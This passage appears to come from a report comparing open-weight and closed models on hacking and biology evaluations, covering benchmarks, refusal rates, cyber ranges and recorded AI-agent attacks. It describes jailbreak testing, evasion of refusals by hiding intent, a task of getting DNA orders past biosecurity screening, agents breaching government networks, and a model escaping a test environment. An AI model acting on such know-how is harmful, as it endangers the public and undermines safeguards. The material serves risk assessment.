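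The choice of flaws in a test also affects the ranking. Most models did better on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact code format for browsers, than on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Compiler flaws require reasoning about several rounds of automatic changes to a program, and they rarely cause an obvious crash. The type of flaw made little difference to Mythos Preview's score, so a test with more WebAssembly flaws would raise most models' scores relative to Mythos Preview's.

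A lag measured on puzzles may not apply to exploits. AISI's four- and five-month figures are reasonable averages because its 70 tasks mix several skills, but the lag in building exploits for well-defended software could be longer.

### Newer open-weight models

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, brought a large improvement in exploit development. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done in April. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that favors restricting such models, but government testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a September 17 assessment. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞,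 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

Open-weight models still lagged, because closed models had improved too. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than the four months AISI had found for GLM-5.2 on its short tasks, but the two figures come from different tests and don't show that open-weight models fell further behind. Closed models have continued to advance since, and in December two versions of GPT-6 solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, 2026).

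One November result suggests a much smaller gap. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model scored only slightly below Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model with restricted access, in tests by the evaluation company Vals. Those tests involve breaking into computer networks, so they may measure different skills from ExploitBench. One close result is not enough to dismiss the lags that AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI measured.

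Future scores may also become harder to interpret. In October, Moonshot AI announced that it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If other developers do the same, a low cyber score will no longer indicate that a model is weak overall, and evaluators will need to check whether further training can restore its hacking ability.

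### Known flaws and refusals

The newest broad comparison, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), covers software more ordinary than a browser engine. Most of its 430 tasks are based on publicly known flaws in real software. Saebo and colleagues gave them to seven closed models and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, which are open-weight.

Each task has three parts, which the model attempts separately. It must find and explain a flaw, write a small demonstration that the flaw is real, and build an exploit. For the last two parts, the model also receives a description of the flaw. Each model gets 1,290 requests in total, and Saebo and colleagues could verify success automatically for 401 of them. For most demonstrations and exploits, they ran the model's work against both the faulty and the repaired software, and counted it as a success only if it worked on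 the faulty version and failed on the repaired one.

Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4 by how much work would remain to turn it into an attack. A demonstration rated 1 only shows that the flaw exists, while one rated 4 already does the damage or needs only trivial changes to do so. Saebo and colleagues classed requests for explanations and for demonstrations rated 1 or 2 as safe, and requests for demonstrations rated 3 or 4 and for any exploit as risky. This boundary is a matter of judgment, and two experts put the same demonstration on opposite sides of it in 18% of comparisons.

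GLM 5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from a hosting company's filter. The three open-weight models had verified success rates of 62% to 68% on safe requests and 59% to 64% on risky ones.

Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration or an exploit, including the 157 demonstrations that the experts considered lower-risk. Their success rate on risky requests was therefore zero. Of the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 22% of risky requests and GPT-5.6 Terra on 41%.

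CyberDualEval counts a refusal as a failure, so its success rates combine capability with willingness and don't show that the open-weight models are better hackers. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted only 38% of the safe requests but succeeded on 78% of the ones it accepted. In CAISI's tests, which switched off the closed models' filters, the closed models were well ahead. CyberDualEval is a better guide to what a user could get from each model as its provider offers it, and by that measure the open-weight models provided the most help with attacks.

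Kimi K3 failed on all 41 browser flaws, far below the success rate of about 60% here, but the two results involve different models and flaws that take different amounts of work to exploit. Experts gave 45% of the CyberDualEval demonstrations the highest rating, so for those flaws, proving that the flaw exists is almost the same as exploiting it. In V8, getting from a proven flaw to a working exploit takes several difficult stages.

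Saebo and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro to build exploits, first without help and then with a working demonstration of the flaw.

| Rating of the demonstration | Model | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

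The improvement at rating 4 is expected because those demonstrations are nearly finished attacks. It is more surprising that both models built exploits for about half or more of these flaws from only a written description. Neither model built an exploit for any of nine additional flaws whose demonstrations had the lowest rating, even when given a working demonstration.

Several features of the study limit the precision of its figures. Each model ran only once, so there are no error bars. The researchers verified only requests for which an automatic check was feasible, and simple flaws may be easier to check. Many of the flaws also have published exploits, which the models may have seen in training.

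Other tests also found low refusal rates. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks and none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Low refusal rates can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models refused to help with some of the defensive work, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself.

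Providers' filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals in CyberDualEval (99.5%). In 12 cases, these systems intervened only after Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had produced a working demonstration or exploit.

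## Can open-weight models carry out a whole network attack alone?

In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network without human help, in one of ten attempts. The network was small and had nobody defending it. The strongest closed models completed the same attack six or seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access.

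### Why a chain of steps is harder than its parts

Most steps in a network attack depend on earlier ones, so a single failure can end the attempt. If a model has an independent 95% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is 0.95³², or about 19%.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

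Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples the chance of finishing a long attack. That four-point difference would be hard to detect on a set of 70 separate tasks like AISI's, so two models with similar scores on short tasks can have very different chances of completing a long attack.

The steps of a real attack depend on each other and vary in difficulty. A model that misunderstands the network early may carry the mistake through the whole run, while one that understands it will probably do well on later steps too. When failures cluster in the same runs, the model completes more runs than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, the model finishes the other 95%.

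One very hard step has the opposite effect. A model that always completes 31 of the 32 steps but never completes the other has an average reliability of 97%. The formula predicts that this model will succeed in 36% of runs, but it never finishes. Models can also retry a failed step or look for another route, so reliability per step depends partly on the token budget.

### Results on "The Last Ones"

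The best-documented cyber range is AISI's "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the limit for AISI's separate tasks. Each model usually gets ten runs.

GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average. AISI found that it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the frontier in cyber skills. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar. Both models were further behind on the ranges than on the separate tasks, where their lags were four and five months, but AISI treats the ranges as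 weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3's average includes the one run in which it completed the whole attack, so the other nine runs must have averaged about 15 steps, less than half of the attack.

There were few complete runs, so the true success rates are very uncertain. The intervals below are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which used a later version of Mythos Preview than AISI's first tests.

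| Model | Complete runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Most reliable closed model in the joint K3 assessment | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

Differences between K3 and the other models can still be meaningful even though its interval overlaps with all of theirs. If K3 and the model with seven complete runs had the same true success rate, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time, but the gap between K3 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. The average number of steps is more informative than the number of complete runs, because it also reflects how far the failed runs got.

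The lag is much shorter when counted from the first complete run. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", and Anthropic announced it just over three months before Moonshot AI released K3. But this measure depends heavily on luck. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs, so an earlier model with the same ability as K3 could easily have failed all ten. By the time K3 finished once, the best closed models were finishing most of their runs.

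Cost matters less here than on short tasks, because repeating a cheap run helps only if the model has some chance of finishing. Each failed attempt on a real network also gives the defenders another opportunity to notice. At advertised prices, a full run cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro.

AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond the 100-million-token limit, especially for recent models, which benefit most from larger budgets. A higher limit could raise K3's success rate but also widen its gap with the newest closed models.

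### Weak planning or weak hacking?

A model can stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long operation. AISI points out that the number of completed steps doesn't show which of these happened. For example, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. The next step may have been too hard for it, or it may have lost track of the operation by then.

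K3 completed all 32 steps in one run, so no step on that route was completely beyond it. Its nine failures therefore suggest that it is mainly unreliable rather than incapable, although it may have been lucky at a difficult step in the successful run.

Irregular's tests help separate the two explanations because they include both short tasks and long scenarios. *CyScenarioBench* describes a set of attack scenarios in which the steps depend on each other and the model must choose between routes. According to Irregular, models that do well on individual tasks often fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

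In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved three of the short tasks and showed technical depth comparable to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges, on which those three closed models did better. It often completed the early stages and then failed to build on them. Irregular concluded that its main weakness was sustaining a long attack, rather than a lack of sophisticated techniques. This suggests that weak planning explains the stall on AISI's range, but doesn't prove it, since the two organizations used different networks.

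K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge in Irregular's tests. It kept track of its progress across several systems and recovered from setbacks more consistently than GLM-5.2 had. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and K3 followed a few months later, much as it did on "The Last Ones".

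Closed models have since progressed well beyond a first success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two OpenAI models on CyScenarioBench and a harder test, FrontierCyber. Irregular did not publish a success rate for K3 on CyScenarioBench.

| Model | CyScenarioBench | FrontierCyber: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | At least one success | 0% | 0% | 0% |
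| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 14% | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 63% | 30% | 39% |

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on real devices, databases and online services with their normal defenses in place. Nobody plants flaws in these systems or tells the model where to look. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since both OpenAI models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither solved any challenges in a fourth category, Elite.

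### The Vals benchmark

The best result for an open-weight model comes from Vals' November 2026 cyber offense benchmark, which has two scenarios. In one, the model must enter a company network through a public website. In the other, it must break into one company's network to reach a second. K-News reports the average share of tasks that each model completed across the two:

| Model | Tasks completed |
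|---|---|
| Daybreak (OpenAI, restricted access) | 81% |
| DeepSeek | 73% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 63.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 20% |

An attack cost $2–3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. Researchers at Vals argue that open-weight models now eliminate the extra time that developers hoped to give defenders by restricting access to their strongest models.

The scores are too weak to support that conclusion. They measure how many tasks a model completes, which can differ widely from how often it completes a whole attack. On "The Last Ones", K3 completed more than half of the steps on average but finished only one run in ten. With only two scenarios, the ranking may also depend on whether a particular network suits a particular model. Some specialists warned that developers may have unannounced closed models that are stronger than Daybreak.

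Even so, the benchmark is a reason to doubt that July's results still describe the best open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the weaker of the two open-weight models in AISI's comparison, but four months later a DeepSeek model was nearly level with a specialized closed model. Surprisingly, K3.1 Pro also completed far more of the tasks than K3 did, even though Moonshot AI had deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Either the reduction hardly affected this kind of work, or improvements in planning and persistence more than made up for it.

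### What simulated networks leave out

"The Last Ones" has no defenders and no security software to stop an attack. A model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers deliberately included a route to the goal. The model also starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. These conditions make the range easier than a well-run company network, and completing it is weak evidence that a model could escape notice.

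RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders because models may soon solve nearly every passive network. AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges. Active defenses would also make the results more useful for judging open-weight models, because a model that needs many noisy attempts would do worse than one that gets through quickly.

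AISI has already tested models on a harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. In December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models in the title solved this network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol had achieved the best result on the easier network, "The Last Ones", in July, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Success on the easier network was therefore a poor guide to success on the harder one, and K3's single complete run is even weaker evidence that it could handle a secure network.

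GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model ran with its cyber safeguards off and no security team watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's closed models, so the lag between closed and open-weight models on this range is unknown.

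Some differences between ranges and reality favor the attacker. A range tests one network, while a criminal can try hundreds and needs to breach only the worst-protected one. Real networks may also contain the remains of earlier break-ins. In RAND's tests, one model used progress that a different model had already made, which saved time and money. In a real attack, a person can also step in when a model stalls, so a model that rarely finishes alone could still be a useful assistant.

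### Recorded attacks

Attackers already use open-weight models, but the published cases do not clearly show one breaking into a real network on its own. The most detailed evidence comes from Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July 2026, it described a Chinese-speaking operator who had tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly through an AI agent running on DeepSeek.

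In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent worked from a single initial instruction. It chose its own targets and switched approach when its first one failed. In the second attempt, it probed about 40 systems and found three with vulnerable software, but did not break into any of them. The operator had more success attacking manually, taking data from three organizations and running commands on 11 other systems. The agent exposed the operation by accidentally putting the operator's files on the open internet.

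Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow, because the attacks would have worked on systems with weaker settings. This is plausible, but stronger settings are part of what makes real targets hard to attack, and Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. The failure is also limited evidence of what DeepSeek can't do, because the detailed record covers only one session, from May 2026. Unit 42 also couldn't count all of the operator's targets, because the operator had deleted one list.

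The case is limited evidence about the effects of releasing model weights, because the operator used DeepSeek through the company's own online service. DeepSeek could in principle have monitored the requests or closed the account. OpenAI's safeguards refused rule-breaking requests from an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign, and OpenAI disabled that account before Unit 42 shared its findings. An operator running downloaded weights would not face these controls. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so many attackers may prefer a hosted service with weak controls.

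Another case shows that AI agents can succeed against a real government. The security company Dream studied a four-day operation that compromised 85 government accounts in an Asian country and took more than 2,500 personnel records. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the attack spread to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Up to eight agents worked at the same time. eCommerceNews Asia reports that Dream attributes the attack to an autonomous system built from public AI models and open-source agent software. "Public" could refer to open-weight models or to closed ones that anyone can use, so the case doesn't show that open-weight models were enough.

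Such cases still appear to be rare, or at least rarely discovered. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven incidents involving AI agents between November 2025 and August 2026, including Unit 42's case. One was a model's escape from a test environment, not an attack by a criminal or spy.

More often, the evidence describes experienced people who use AI for parts of the work. The security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their cyberattacks with the help of inexpensive open-source AI (CybersecAsia, *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI*, 2026). The groups used Chinese models with limited safeguards to study targets and write malicious software. It's unclear how much of the increase AI caused, since the groups could also have hired more people or received new orders. But their use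 of AI for parts of the work fits the test results, in which open-weight models are much better at separate tasks than at complete attacks.

Attackers don't always choose the most capable model. K-News, citing WIRED, reports that criminals often use older models, both open and closed, because they are cheaper and easier to work with. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's range, but researchers at the security company Hunt found that attackers had used it alongside Anthropic's Claude Code in a China-linked espionage campaign against governments. Cybersecurity News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that both tools were part of the operation's core workflow and that the attackers' exposed files included victims' source code.

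## What do biology tests show about open-weight models?

The best open-weight models outscore expert biologists on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting and come close to the leading closed models. They trail the closed models by more on questions that require rare specialist knowledge. They also answer dangerous questions far more readily than the most cautious closed models. Most of this evidence comes from SecureBio and developers, because governments have published much less on biology than on hacking.

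### What the written tests measure

Developers rely heavily on written tests because the scores are easy to compare. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was one of the three most common written tests.

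VCT covers practical work with viruses, especially working out why an experiment failed. The questions cover methods that have legitimate uses but could also help someone misuse a virus. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material. Some questions require tacit knowledge, which scientists usually learn in the lab rather than from textbooks. In the version released in July 2026, 172 of the 279 questions require interpreting an image.

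Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and none of the others. There is no partial credit, so scores look low. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the rest, it gets a six-statement question right about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 77% per statement, it gets the question right 21% of the time, and by guessing, less than 2%.

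Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, while the best open-weight models score above 50%. In the six-statement example, those scores correspond to experts misjudging about one statement in four and the models about one in ten.

SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test, and on two related tests it matched the questions to the expert's own field. This makes the comparison with experts demanding for a model, which has to answer every question. But the tests cover only what can be put in a written question. A scientist in the lab also has to carry out the procedure, notice when something looks wrong and try again.

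SecureBio has written three other tests, all of them text-only:

- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on troubleshooting work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse.
- World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on advanced topics that only a handful of specialists know well. The model writes its own answer, and graders check it against a list of points it must include and errors it must avoid.

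### Open-weight and closed scores

The newest scores for open-weight models come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others. For closed models, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the next flagship. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for both tests.

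| Test | Expert reference | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% (text only) | 52.0% (with images) | About 54% |
| MBCT | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 56.2% | About 60% |
| HPCT | 31% | Beam, 61% | 64.7% | – |
| WCB | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 53.2% | 68% |

On the last three tests, the typical expert scored below the reference figure.

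The VCT scores of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 can't be fairly compared because the models took different versions of the test. GLM-5.2 answered only the 107 text questions in the newer version, while GPT-5.5 answered 322 questions in an older version, including some with images. GLM-5.2's higher percentage is therefore no evidence that it knows more virology.

The MBCT comparison is better. Kimi K3 scored three points higher than the pre-release GPT-5.5 and about one point lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organizations three weeks before K3 came out. On HPCT, five open-weight models scored between 60% and 61%, about four points below GPT-5.5. The lowest score among the 13 models was 48.3%, well above the typical expert's.

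These tests are too small for differences of a few points to mean much. On a test of about 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to five percentage points from the choice of questions alone. The results suggest that the best open-weight and closed models perform similarly on laboratory troubleshooting, but they are too imprecise to rank them.

The gap on WCB is too large to dismiss in this way. K3 scored 20 points below GPT-5.6 Sol and also below GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that got 56.2% on the questions it answered. This suggests that K3 was more than seven months behind on rare specialist knowledge, although it was nearly level with the newest closed model on routine laboratory methods.

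Two differences in scoring make the WCB lag uncertain. Reflection AI used three open-weight models as graders, which may have been stricter or more lenient than SecureBio's graders. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions, and if those refusals counted as wrong answers, its score would fall to about 47%, about the same as K3's. Refusals probably explain little of K3's result, because at most one of the 13 open-weight models refused more than 5% of the questions.

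Refusals make some comparisons with older closed models impossible. Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released under stronger biological protections, refused to answer more than half of the questions on MBCT and over 90% of those on HPCT. It scored well on the questions it did answer, but those questions may not be typical of the rest.

Changes to the tests also make it harder to trace progress through developers' own reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that Google and OpenAI had used an early variant of VCT, with slightly different questions, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Google's report also left out the human baseline, while the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 gave no confidence intervals. SecureBio's public dashboard of its own scores, which covers nine companies and more than three years, is a better source for trends.

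### Planning tasks

SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests whether a model can carry out a plan with several steps, which written questions don't show. The model can use software tools but does no laboratory work. Reflection AI ran two of the benchmark's tasks on the same 13 models.

In one task, the model plans how to order a DNA sequence in pieces and have it reassembled, which is routine in legitimate research. Three open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, succeeded in every scored attempt, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten examples at least once, so the task is now too easy to separate the best models.

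In the other, the model tries to get an order past software that screens for dangerous sequences. The best open-weight model averaged 46% of the available marks. Results also varied between attempts. Beam averaged 28%, but 52% when only its best attempt at each example counted. Repeated attempts would help someone who could recognize a good answer, but a novice might not be able to tell which answer was good.

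SecureBio gave a similar task to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals. This version set a new record and got past one commercial screening system in the large majority of attempts, using a known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice. The version intended for release refused the task outright. Beam did not refuse in any of its attempts.

Reflection AI's two test tasks have only ten examples each, and nobody ordered any DNA. The results show skill with biological software, but not that a company would accept the order or that the plan would work in a laboratory.

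### Which models refuse dangerous questions?

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured how often 52 models from ten developers refuse biological questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts for SecureBio and sorted them into three sets:

- 249 requests for information so dangerous that a model should refuse everyone
- 149 requests about research that has legitimate uses but is open to misuse, which a model should answer only for verified researchers
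- 144 harmless questions, some of them deliberately close to a dangerous topic, which a model should always answer

Each model received every prompt ten times, with no attempt to trick it into answering. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each reply contained the specific information requested. A reply with only general background counted as a refusal, but a partial answer with warnings did not.

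The table shows the share of the 398 risky requests that some of the models refused. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading closed models on July 2, 2026, a few weeks after the first runs.

| Model | First run | July 2 run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
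| gpt-oss-120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | – |

Every open-weight model refused less than half of the risky requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused the most, while Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused less than 30%. Many older closed models also refused very little. Models in OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused about 11–26% of the requests, and those in Google's Gemini 2.5 series refused 9–12%. Since then, several closed developers have tightened their safeguards much more than most open-weight developers have.

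Much of that tightening happened outside the models. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the risky requests, while Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, refused only 28%. Marshall and colleagues attribute such differences to the stronger protections that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points when Google began to block requests before they reached the model. Google could make this change for every user within weeks because it hosts the model.

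Stricter safeguards can also block legitimate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. Nearly all the harmless questions that were refused were close to a dangerous topic. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered almost all harmless questions after its refusal rate rose, so stricter safeguards do not always have this effect.

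Models sometimes give useful information even when they refuse a task. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 the screening task from ABC-Bench, the model fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but even then it usually submitted a partly correct answer.

### Do closed safeguards still matter?

DeepSeek V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky requests at least some of the time. Combining it with five other permissive models raised the total to only 388. Anyone looking for an answer therefore needs just one permissive model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strongest closed safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

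The argument depends on how good the permissive models' answers are, and BioTIER doesn't measure whether they are correct. DeepSeek V3.1 refused almost nothing, but it was already well behind the frontier when SecureBio tested it. SecureBio also relies on Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail by about four months in general capability. The gap may be even shorter on laboratory troubleshooting, and the argument is strong there. K3 seems to have been further behind on rare specialist knowledge, so safeguards on closed models may still keep an expert with bad intentions from getting help they couldn't find elsewhere.

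Correct answers also don't guarantee success in the laboratory. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage.

Results from more recent open-weight models show that low refusal rates are partly the developers' choice. When Reflection AI ran the same BioTIER prompts in November 2026, Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the risky requests, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120B 61%, while the other ten open-weight models refused 36% or less. Beam still answered 97% of the harmless questions.

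Reflection AI's refusal rates can't be compared directly with SecureBio's. The refusal rate of gpt-oss-120B was 14 percentage points higher in Reflection AI's run even though the model's weights had not changed, so the difference must come from the test settings or the graders. Reflection AI used larger models as graders, including gpt-oss-120B itself. The ranking within Reflection AI's run is more reliable than the percentages, and in it two newer models refused more often than the model that had refused most in SecureBio's study.

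### Independent evaluations of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2

An independent safety evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, published in 2026, found that its dual-use ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer weapons-related requests. Kimi K2.5 also refused less often in BioTIER, where it turned down fewer than 30% of the risky requests, compared with at least 65% for GPT-5.2 and just over 90% for Claude Opus 4.5.

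SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks and refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities."

A lag of a few months is plausible for GLM-5.2, given its scores of 56% on VCT and 61% on HPCT. Its refusal rate of zero should be read more cautiously, because the same model refused a third of the risky requests in BioTIER. The most likely reason is that BioTIER includes many requests no ordinary researcher would make, whereas a dual-use task can look like normal laboratory work. As in CAISI's cyber tests, obvious signs of bad intent seem to trigger GLM-5.2's trained refusals, and a careful user would leave those signs out.

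### What governments have published

CAISI included biology in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, but only to test safeguards. It asked the model a private set of sensitive questions, with and without publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). GLM-5.2 fully complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, though it answered less often than the other Chinese models. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

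CAISI ran the American models with their normal filters on and the Chinese models without added filters, so much of the difference may come from the filters rather than the models' training.

CAISI states that its test of GLM-5.2 measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy." It scored detail by counting how many keywords relevant to the request appeared in each answer, so a wrong answer that used the right vocabulary would score as highly as a correct one. A high score could therefore come from a model that is willing to help but lacks the knowledge to be dangerous.

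CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 two general science tests that include biology. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it scored 91.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%) and four points below GPT-5.5. On short olympiad-style science problems, it scored 74.5%, compared with 79.5% for Opus 4.8. CAISI did not publish separate biology scores, and neither test covers the laboratory troubleshooting that VCT tests.

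Neither CAISI nor the UK AISI appears to have published a test of dangerous biological capability for any named open-weight model. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software, general science and mathematics. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models was about hacking, as was the AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, which scored highest among open-weight models on two of SecureBio's four written tests.

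The institutes may have run biology tests privately, and they have good reason to withhold details that could help someone choose a model for harmful work. But they have not published even a summary, so there is no government estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology to compare with the four to seven months that AISI found for hacking. The best available scores come from Reflection AI, which was testing its own model against its competitors' models.

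## Did older models help people do biology they could not do before?

Closed models from mid-2025 helped novices do much better on written plans and computer-based biology tasks. In the largest laboratory trial, however, novices with access to such models were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices with only the internet. Nearly all the evidence comes from closed models, so it applies to open-weight models only if models with similar test scores give people similar help.

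### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without AI models. This makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in their results that is too large to be chance is probably due to the models. The group without models can still use the internet, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little.

A written exam tests the model alone. An expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms, and the exam ends once the model answers. In a trial, a person using the model has to notice the problem, describe it, recognize a bad answer and act on a good one. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the model can answer correctly.

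### The 2025 laboratory trial

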